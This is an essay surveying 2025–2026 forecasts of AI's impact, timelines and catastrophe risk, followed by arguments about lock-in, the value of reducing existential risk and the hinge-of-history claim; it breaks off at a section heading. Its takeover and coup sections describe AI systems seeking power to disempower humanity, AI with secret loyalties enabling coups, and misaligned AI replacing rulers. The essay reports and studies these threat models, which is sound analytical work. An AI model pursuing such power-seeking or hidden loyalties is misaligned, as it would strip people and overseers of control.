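In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using Silver's Technological Richter Scale. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to Level 8 (a "technology of the century"), 24% to Level 9 (a "technology of the millennium"), 11% to Level 10 (the top of the scale) and 30% to Level 7 or below. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers for Levels 8 to 10 (34%, 23% and 8.5%), while the public expected a smaller effect.

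The institute had asked the panel the same question nine months earlier. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' answers changed the most. Their most common choice for the most likely level rose from 7 to 8.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level expected for 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Average level expected for 2040, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
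| Year by which AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share who expect AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Experts and superforecasters are more hopeful than the public, but also more inclined to expect a serious accident or attack. This makes sense if they differ from the public mainly in expecting AI to matter more.

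The experts' 11% chance of Level 10, a new epoch within 14 years, matters most for the turning-point claim, though "technology of the century" is the natural headline. If the scale's tenfold steps are taken literally, that 11% chance accounts for about four-fifths of the impact the experts expect on average. The scale is too crude to rely on that fraction, but a one-in-nine chance of Level 10 is startling for a panel like this to report.

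The experts' shorter-term forecasts, from 2025, are more moderate. The median expert expected that by 2030 Americans would use generative AI in 18% of their working hours and AI would consume 7% of the country's electricity. The median expert also expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with the 6.8% that recent trends implied.

### Dates for AGI

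The panel uses the strict definition of AGI, with the 90th-percentile professional as the standard. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also give an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

It is tempting to shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", and the institute's own heading comes close to doing so. But the dates apply only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039. The chance passes one half some time between 2050 and 2065. (Multiplying a group's medians is only approximate, but the correction is too large to ignore.)

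### Catastrophe

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people at today's population) dies within a five-year period. They answered once assuming slow AI progress until 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. The median expert gave 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 in the slow case, and 5% and 10% in the rapid case. In the rapid case, the same experts put the risk of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100, so they attribute most of that risk to AI.

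In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would turn authoritarian by 2040.

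These figures don't measure existential catastrophe, since humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people, and it could permanently lose its freedom without mass death.

### What economists expect from very capable AI

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put similar questions about the American economy to economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected growth of about 2.5% a year, slightly above the usual official and private forecasts.

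They then asked people to suppose that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In this scenario, AI researchers can finish years of work in months or days, robots can help in any home or factory, and all of this is as cheap and reliable as human labour. Economists still forecast growth of only 3.5% a year. They expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of all wealth. Across the expert groups, respondents attributed about half of the fall in the labour force to AI, or around ten million jobs.

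For MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress to happen in a decade, technology alone would have to grow 12.5% a year. When asked to imagine AI about as capable as their argument requires, the economists expected less than a third of that growth. Many of them pointed to slow adoption and the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. But machines have never been able to do most human work, so past growth rates may be a poor guide to this scenario. The economists were also considerably more uncertain about it.

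Karger and colleagues also separated disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about what very capable AI would do to the economy. The second explained most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes. Better measurements of AI's abilities will therefore not settle the argument about growth, because people who agree about those abilities still disagree about their effects. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers, but only 13.7% supported a job guarantee, which was much more popular with the public than with economists.

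### Checking the forecasts

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked panelists whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. The median expert gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, about 14 months after the survey closed.

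The proof arrived before the first deadline, so the 10% figure is a better test of the forecast than the more respectable 60%. It gives a Brier score of 0.81, where lower is better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A quarter of the experts had given 3% or less, and nine in ten had given less than 45%.

One surprise of this kind doesn't discredit a panel, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Some of the low forecasts also had little to do with AI. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and many doubters said this made the early dates almost impossible. Others doubted the technology. One expert wrote that the current generation of AI seemed unable to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all", which may well have been true that summer. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since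 used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which should help mathematicians understand it.

The panel's task-length forecasts became outdated even faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the longest software tasks a model can complete with 80% success, where length means the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median member of the public expected 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. That exceeded the public's forecast for December and came within 20 minutes of the experts'. This one model had doubled the record, and less than one and a half further doublings would bring it to eight hours, the level experts had expected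 by 2030.

Another forecast also underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

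Forecasters showed the same bias before the panel existed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews 38 questions from a 2022 contest that can now be scored. Participants underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters underestimated it most, so skill at predicting elections and wars evidently did not carry over to AI.

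Overestimates have mostly concerned things other than test scores. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* describes an earlier contest in which forecasters also underestimated test scores, but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. Prominent people have often overestimated what AI would do in practice. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and marked four of them as misses. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete. The site picks the most publicized predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about AI leaders in general.

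The record suggests moving the panel's forecasts of AI's abilities to earlier dates, but it gives no similar reason to move the forecasts of growth or jobs. Forecasters can underestimate how soon AI will gain new abilities while also overestimating how quickly people will put them to use. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between invention and adoption would lead one to expect both mistakes.

### Faster and slower forecasts from November 2026

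The AI Futures Project, a small research group, expects much faster change than the panel. It became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace, and they later raised the figure to 75%. They were grading their own work, but they published an unfavorable result.

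Their forecasts have since moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

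Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by that date below 4%. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

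They checked this with several methods, most of which point to between early 2027 and mid-2028. The methods share much of their evidence, including METR's estimate and Anthropic's figures about its own work, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3 times. One method keeps only the runs of the old model that match the new estimate, so it relies on futures the group had recently considered very unlikely. Lifland and colleagues admit that they have not worked out why the model failed and that they published in a hurry.

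Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In a debate with Kokotajlo that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted later that month, Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce extreme superintelligence within three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. They disagree mainly about whether the software feedback loop would sustain itself, and Erdil doesn't think the evidence for that is strong enough. But they agreed that even the lower probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

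Patel's forecast has also changed a lot. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was "moderately bearish in the short term", partly because developers were still training skills into models one by one, which would be pointless if the models could soon learn as people do. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) forecasts superintelligence by 2030.

Erdil, the sceptic in that debate, gave a median of 2040, which is at least ten years earlier than the panel's median for AGI. Part of the gap may be due to timing, because the panel answered in the spring, before the autumn's results in mathematics. Differing definitions explain less of the gap than usual, because Lifland and colleagues' top milestone requires more ability than the panel's AGI, and they still expect it decades sooner.

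### How such numbers mislead

Murphy and colleagues misinterpreted a forecast in the panel's first report. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario, in which it writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes every software engineer. But panelists had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose that scenario in December 2030. An expert who expects 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid" may be almost certain that it will lose the vote. After readers pointed this out, the institute changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". Even a 23% chance that "rapid" would be the closest match would not mean a 23% chance that it would come true, because it could be the closest of the three scenarios without having come true.

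Whether a forecast counts as right can also depend on small differences in wording. In the 2026 survey on risks, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this, because Anthropic had already released the models.

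The panel may not represent experts in general. The organisers listed about 4,000 candidates, most of whom did not take part. Of those who did, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI developer, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave some answers more weight to correct for these gaps, and their main results barely changed. Weighting can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as interest in forecasting.

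Many forecasters also have a stake in the answer. Erdil works for a frontier developer, and the AI Futures Project campaigns for a pause in development, which short timelines make more urgent. Narayanan, who has argued for years that AI's effects will be gradual, co-wrote the panel paper. But the panel's industry employees, economists, computer scientists and policy researchers give much the same forecasts, so a forecaster's employer seems to matter less than one might fear.

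The experts also disagree more than a single median shows. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from experts' doubts about their own answers, and half from disagreement between them. In a typical case, the median forecast for AI's share of working hours in 2030 was 18%, but a quarter of experts said 9% or less and a quarter said 30% or more. The experts also started from an estimate of 2%, which the economists who produced it later revised to between 1.6% and 6.6%.

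## Whether the effects could be permanent

The panel's forecasts stop at 2100, and a change that looks enormous then could have faded by 2400. AI warrants more concern than people gave to electricity only if its effects have the stronger kind of permanence, lock-in.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman call a feature of the world locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was very uncertain before that moment and far fewer outcomes are likely after it. MacAskill, writing for the research organisation Forethought, favours this definition in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) because it covers rulers who could change course but never will. It also allows a locked-in world to keep changing. Suppose that either the United States or China dominates the world after superintelligence arrives, and that the future is permanently better or worse depending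 on which one does. That would count as lock-in even if the winner's system of government changed many times.

History seems to count against permanent effects. Hitler's "thousand-year Reich" lasted twelve years and the Soviet Union sixty-nine. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball moves unpredictably but always comes to rest. The analogy shows only that past upheaval doesn't guarantee future upheaval. The ball stops because of friction, so anyone who expects history to settle down has to explain what would cause that.

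MacAskill argues that AI could remove the usual causes of change. Rulers die, they cannot choose what the next generation will value, and they cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after death. Rebellions, inventions and foreign enemies also upset their plans. Whether AI could remove enough of these causes depends on how the lock-in comes about.

### Extinction and takeover by AI

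Extinction is the clearest case of a permanent effect, because no one would survive to rebuild. But MacAskill thinks another civilisation might eventually take our place. If most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation at more than 50%. If none did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, the chance that neither happens is 25%. For someone who thinks the replacements would do as well as humans, preventing extinction is then worth about 75% less than it first appears. Both figures are guesses, and there is hardly any evidence for the one about aliens.

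The case for expecting an AI takeover starts from the claim that power would help AI systems reach their goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the argument that advanced systems would, under certain assumptions, seek power in dangerous ways for this reason. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, develops this argument from four premises: developers will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100; somebody will build it, because of competition and poor coordination; some of these systems will have the wrong goals, because alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) is hard; and such systems will try to disempower humanity, because doing so serves a wide range of goals.

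Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about a 41% chance. People who reject the conclusion mostly doubt one of these premises, and far fewer doubt that a completed takeover would last. AI systems in control of factories and weapons could copy and repair themselves, would not die of old age, and would have reason to stop people from regaining power. They might fight each other, but that would not necessarily help people.

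An AI takeover need not end civilisation, since the AI would probably build its own. MacAskill points out that calling this a permanent loss means judging an AI civilisation to be worse than a human one. Most people will readily make that judgement, but they cannot then also claim that no one can judge the long-run value of different human futures.

### Seizure of power by a few people

Tom Davidson, who wrote a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups with Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, ranks such coups second in importance only to takeover by AI. The usual protection against a coup is that it needs many people to cooperate. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, their attempt collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, an order that automated forces might have obeyed.

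In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson discusses three conditions that would make a coup easier: AI systems openly loyal to one person, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable AI. He thinks the first could be enough for a coup. In his example, tension with China leads the United States to rush AI into its armed forces. The president insists that military AI must obey the commander-in-chief, just as drones have always obeyed their operators, and prevails over critics. Later the president ignores a legal limit on his power, and robots send home the protesters who gather. The president doesn't need a superintelligence to devise a brilliant strategy, and may hardly need to use violence.

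Companies could also try to seize a country. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has done so with its own weapons. One obstacle is that soldiers have to operate the weapons, and they are committed to the rule of law. Another is that several manufacturers would have to conspire, because no single one supplies everything. A company whose AI ran most of a country's autonomous weapons would face neither obstacle.

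Davidson says less about why the new rulers would stay in power. Once people seize control, he says, "they just hang onto control." The best reason to believe this is that soldiers, officials and striking workers have brought down many past dictators, and a ruler with enough AI would no longer depend on them. Even if no one could overthrow such a ruler, old age would still end their rule.

Rivals are a better reason for doubt. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asks why other people would not use powerful AI to stop the plotters. They might well do so if their AI were of similar quality, so much depends on how far ahead the plotters are. Foreign countries could also resist, as the Allies did when they destroyed Hitler's regime. MacAskill accepts that lock-in within one country would last only if that country came to dominate the world or could hold its share of power indefinitely. But outsiders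 don't always intervene. North Korea's regime has outlived the Soviet Union, and its nuclear weapons make an invasion very dangerous.

Unreliable AI would make a coup less durable, but ordinary people would not get their power back, so it protects the public only if would-be plotters know that it is unreliable. Davidson expects that if the ruler's AI only appeared to be loyal, misaligned AI would eventually replace the ruler. A participant in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* adds that plotters must trust AI to seize power for them and cannot easily use people to keep it in check. A coup could therefore make a takeover by AI easier.

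### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a coup or rebellion by AI. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. Few people notice the second reason because it has been true of every society so far.

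Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and pay for work has made up about 60% of output for over a century, so the economy is mostly people making things for other people. If AI did the work, most of the money would stop going to workers, and consumers would have less influence over what firms produce. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would also have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

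Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and need less from their citizens. Even these states have needed people. The Shah of Iran drew most of his revenue from oil, but striking oil workers cut production in late 1978, and the army declared itself neutral the following February. Kulveit and colleagues say that past systems, however abhorrent, still relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A state with automated oil fields and an automated army would not depend on workers and soldiers in this way.

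AI could disempower people relatively or absolutely. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than ever but decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain food, land or energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them, and extinction becomes possible. Relative disempowerment could be permanent without anyone feeling poorer, which would make it hard to organise against.

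People might see the danger and use the state to protect themselves, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. Competition also makes resistance harder, since firms and countries that keep people in charge may lose to those that don't.

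Retired people complicate this argument. They do little paid work and receive large sums from the state, yet politicians in democracies court them because they vote, so political rights can outlast economic usefulness. But retired people live among working relatives and fellow citizens who would object if a government stopped counting retirees' votes, and human officials count those votes. Nobody knows whether such rights would survive if nearly everyone were economically unnecessary.

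*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account along with a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. A slow process gives voters and governments decades to change its direction, perhaps after an accident or a political backlash. Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss "effectively irreversible", but they say more about why people would lose influence than about why they could never regain it. The later stages, in which the state no longer needs people even to enforce its orders, are the ones that could be permanent.

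### Values and institutions that do not age

People could also use AI to preserve a chosen set of values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible to run institutions that pursue chosen goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. In MacAskill's summary of their method, a dominant power would write a constitution, which could be very complex, and align an AGI to enforce it. It would design all military and police AI to obey the constitution and refer disputes to this AGI. It would also store copies of the AGI in many places and periodically reload the original to check that the working versions had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

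Copying errors are the easiest threat to deal with. Suppose there are ten copies of a goal, each with a 1% chance of corruption in a given year, and engineers repair damaged copies from sound ones every year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion. But a design flaw or an order to rewrite the goal would affect every copy. A perfectly copied goal can also lead to surprising decisions. For example, an AI with a perfect copy of James Madison's goals would still have to work out what the right to bear arms means for a swarm of autonomous drones.

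Individual rulers might last too. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such a regime would face neither a succession crisis nor disloyal officers. Ordinary people might also make their own beliefs permanent if they learned to edit their minds. A zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt, and strong social pressure might lead many others to do the same.

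The effects could become permanent without a dictator. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty by building it into all their military and police AI, provided each could verify what the other had built. And if people could choose the values of the AI systems and children they created, they might unintentionally make the morality of their own time permanent. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances mainly because older scientists die and a new generation grows up with better ideas. If moral progress works the same way, a society that designs its successors to agree with it could stop improving morally.

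None of these methods has to work permanently on the first attempt. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenchment leads to a longer one. For example, a government that is secure for ten years can use that time to develop the means to stay secure for fifty.

AI could just as easily speed up change. Dissidents could use it to organise and persuade, and a ruler who lived for a thousand years would have all that time to reconsider. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to accelerate cultural change so much that people can no longer keep up. This conflicts less with the fear of lock-in than it seems to, because fashions, beliefs and technologies could all change faster than ever while people permanently had no say in them.

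The argument for lock-in is stronger as a claim that lock-in could become possible than as a prediction that it will happen. Somebody would have to want to preserve something, solve alignment well enough to do it, and hold off every rival in the meantime. MacAskill expects uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. His estimate is a personal judgement, not the output of a model.

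### Thorstad's calculation

The possibility of permanent loss does not by itself imply that preventing it matters more than almost anything else, although many people infer that it does. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) shows in *High risk, low reward* that this inference needs a further assumption, even granting that the future could be very valuable.

Suppose that each century of human existence is worth *v*, and that in every century humanity has the same chance *r* of dying out. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up the value of all the centuries, each weighted by the chance of surviving it, gives the expected value of the future:

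*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose that a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. The policy gains exactly *f* × *v*, whatever the level of risk. A 10% cut shows why:

- **At a risk of 20%,** the cut brings the risk down to 18%, so the chance of survival rises by 2 percentage points. Surviving is worth 5*v*, the present century plus an expected four more. The gain is 0.02 × 5*v* = 0.1*v*.
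- **At a risk of 0.1%,** the chance of survival rises by only 0.01 percentage points, but surviving is worth 1,000*v*. The gain is 0.0001 × 1,000*v* = 0.1*v*.

When risk is high, the policy prevents more of it but protects a shorter future, and the two effects cancel out. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only *v*, one century's worth of value. That is still a great deal, since it covers the lives of billions of people, but it is far less than the astronomical benefit that many writers on existential risk have in mind.

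Thorstad tries several ways of making the gain larger. If the value of each century grows linearly, the same 10% cut gains 50*v* when the risk is 0.2% per century but half of *v* when it is 20%. If the policy cuts risk by 10% in this century and every later one, it gains five-ninths of *v* at a risk of 20%. In both cases, people who think the risk is high should expect a smaller gain from reducing it.

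The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for *N* centuries (Sagan's "time of perils") and then falls permanently to a much lower level. The table shows the gain from a 10% cut in this century's risk, calculated with Thorstad's formula.

| Risk per century after the time of perils | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
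|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

(A sentence in Thorstad's paper gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but his own formula and table give 16.)

When the danger lasts a single century, the formula simplifies to *f* × *v* × (risk now ÷ risk later), so a higher risk today makes reducing it more valuable. A risk of 20% now and 0.01% later is a ratio of 2,000, and a tenth of that is 200. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before it ends, so reducing the risk in one century achieves little beyond that century.

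The case for exceptional importance therefore depends on the danger being short and followed by near-perfect safety. It is easy to underestimate how safe that later period must be. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, warns against confusing the risk in one period with the total risk over many. At a risk of 0.1% per century, humanity has about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a million years. At 0.01%, it has about a 37% chance.

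Uncertainty supports the claim of exceptional importance more than Thorstad's conclusion might suggest. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance that the risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever. The expected gain from the same 10% cut is about 16*v*, nearly all of it from the case where the risk falls. Rejecting the claim therefore requires thinking that a time of perils is very improbable, not just doubting it.

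### Whether AI would end the danger

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect a time of perils and finds all three too weak. Humanity may grow wiser, but nobody has explained how that would cut risk a thousandfold. Rich societies may spend more on safety, as they tend to do with pollution, but the main dangers come from new technology, and safety research can create dangers of its own. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but would do little to stop a superintelligence or an engineered disease from reaching Mars. Thorstad sets aside a fourth reason, that AI might end the danger, because it raises too many questions for one paper.

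AI does offer a better reason than the other three. Some risks recur for as long as a situation lasts, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries keep nuclear weapons, but others arise only during a transition. If the main danger is that people lose control of the first superintelligent systems, those who get through that transition do not face the same danger again every century. Aligned AI could then help with other risks, for example by spotting new diseases early and designing vaccines within days. MacAskill adds that a civilisation that had discovered almost everything would face no more upheavals from new technology. If AI compressed centuries of research into decades, we might reach that point soon.

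The same acceleration could bring dangerous inventions sooner. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is that it gives people power and lowers the barriers to making dangerous technologies. Alignment would not remove that danger, because an AI that does what its user wants will also help a user who wants to cause a plague. Nielsen thinks much alignment work even speeds progress towards catastrophic abilities. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities set out what the hopeful version requires: risk must be high now, largely because of misaligned AI; people must then build aligned AI and deploy it properly; and risk must fall drastically and remain very low for a long time. Building and deploying aligned AI does not guarantee that risk will fall and stay low. Every later generation of AI might also have to be aligned, which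 would make the transition a recurring risk.

The best argument that risk would stay low relies on something stable enough to keep it low, such as a world government or a treaty that AI enforces. Bostrom has suggested that AI might place civilisation under a single authority able to manage such risks. These mechanisms would use lock-in for a good purpose, but an authority that could prevent anyone from building a doomsday weapon for the next million years could probably also prevent anyone from replacing it.

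Thorstad's model does not capture this problem. It gives every surviving century the same value *v*, so a million years under copies of Stalin would be as good as a million years of freedom. If centuries under a permanent tyranny were worth a tenth as much, a future with 0.01% risk per century would be worth about 1,000*v* instead of 10,000*v*, a loss as great as a 90% chance of immediate extinction. Defences that worked without a central authority, such as ones that let every country protect itself but not conquer another, would avoid part of the problem. Whether AI will favour defence in this way is unknown.

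## Whether this is the time when action counts most

Even if AI could permanently settle the course of history, the people alive today might not be the best placed to influence it. The hinge of history claim is that they are, or very nearly. MacAskill makes the most detailed case against it. He wants to know whether someone who cares about the distant future should spend money now or invest it for later generations to spend.

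Money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If its return exceeds economic growth by one percentage point a year, its share of the world economy also grows sevenfold. A donor who spends today gives up that growth, so today's opportunities have to be extraordinary to justify spending now. MacAskill therefore tests the demanding claim that we are among the million or so most influential people out of the astronomical number who will ever live.

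### The odds before any evidence

MacAskill begins with the prior, the probability a person should give the claim before looking at any evidence. He treats each of us as a random draw from everyone who ever lives, a rule philosophers call the self-sampling assumption. Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a Scot with no other information should put the chance of being among its 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million.

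Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and even one billion people per century would add up to ten thousand trillion over that time. If people settled a thousandth of the galaxy's stars, a trillion trillion could follow us, and the chance of being among the million most influential would be one in a million trillion. MacAskill also gives a far more cautious figure of a hundred trillion people to come, which makes the chance 1 in 100 million, about the same as winning a lottery.

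Strong enough evidence can overcome a low prior. The usual measure of its strength is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the new odds. Here the prior odds are 1 to 100 million. Reaching a probability of 1 in 10, or odds of 1 to 9, takes a factor of about 11 million, which MacAskill rounds to 10 million.

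By comparison, a well-run randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance (*p* = 0.05) gives a factor of about 3, and statisticians regard 100 as decisive. Reaching 11 million would take about 15 such trials, all independent and all supporting the same conclusion. The arguments for an approaching lock-in or a time of perils are informal and concern events that have not happened, and MacAskill sees little reason to give them more weight than one good trial.

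### Reasons to distrust a flattering conclusion

A low prior does not by itself rule out a claim. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, yet we believe it when we see it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them, because that would explain the result much better than luck. MacAskill thinks the belief "I live at the most important time in history" resembles the perfectly ordered pack, because bad reasoning could easily produce it. Anyone who arrives at that belief should therefore check the reasoning first.

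The belief that one's own time matters most is very old. In the third century BC, Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states without delay, because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". MacAskill uses Li Si to illustrate how easily people see the importance of current events, while they take the past for granted and cannot picture the future. Li Si exaggerated, but the moment really was unusual. The king united China in 221 BC, and although his dynasty collapsed within 15 years, emperors ruled the country for most of the next two thousand years.

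MacAskill tried to measure this bias in an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). People who lived through the birth of Christianity, the Reformation, the start of the Industrial Revolution or the world wars could all have found good evidence that they were living at the most influential time. If only one of the past hundred centuries gave people this impression falsely, the impression is at most 100 times more likely in a century that really is the most influential than in one that isn't. That would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. MacAskill ended up giving this century a 0.1% to 1% chance of being the most influential, though he called the range "very made-up".

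People often make similar claims about AI. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, Garton Ash (2026) describes a friend at Stanford welcoming him to "the foothills of the singularity", and quotes the writer Robert Wright's view that "never before" has the near future held so many wildly transformative possibilities. Wright may well be right, but Li Si said much the same about his own time.

Memory may add to the effect. In his paper *2006* (2007), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber listed great events that seem to arrive at ever shorter intervals, each about half as long as the last. He then suggested that the pattern may arise because people and history books give the same amount of space to much longer stretches of time the further back they go. If so, history would seem to speed up towards the present no matter when it was written.

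People can also underestimate how much is changing in their own time. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that most of us are not used to living in "moving history" and cannot truly imagine it. At least for what AI can do, the forecasting record fits his view better than it fits a general habit of exaggeration, since even the superforecasters expected too little. The known biases are a good reason to check the arguments about AI, but they don't show whether those arguments claim too much or too little.

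### Whether leverage grows with knowledge

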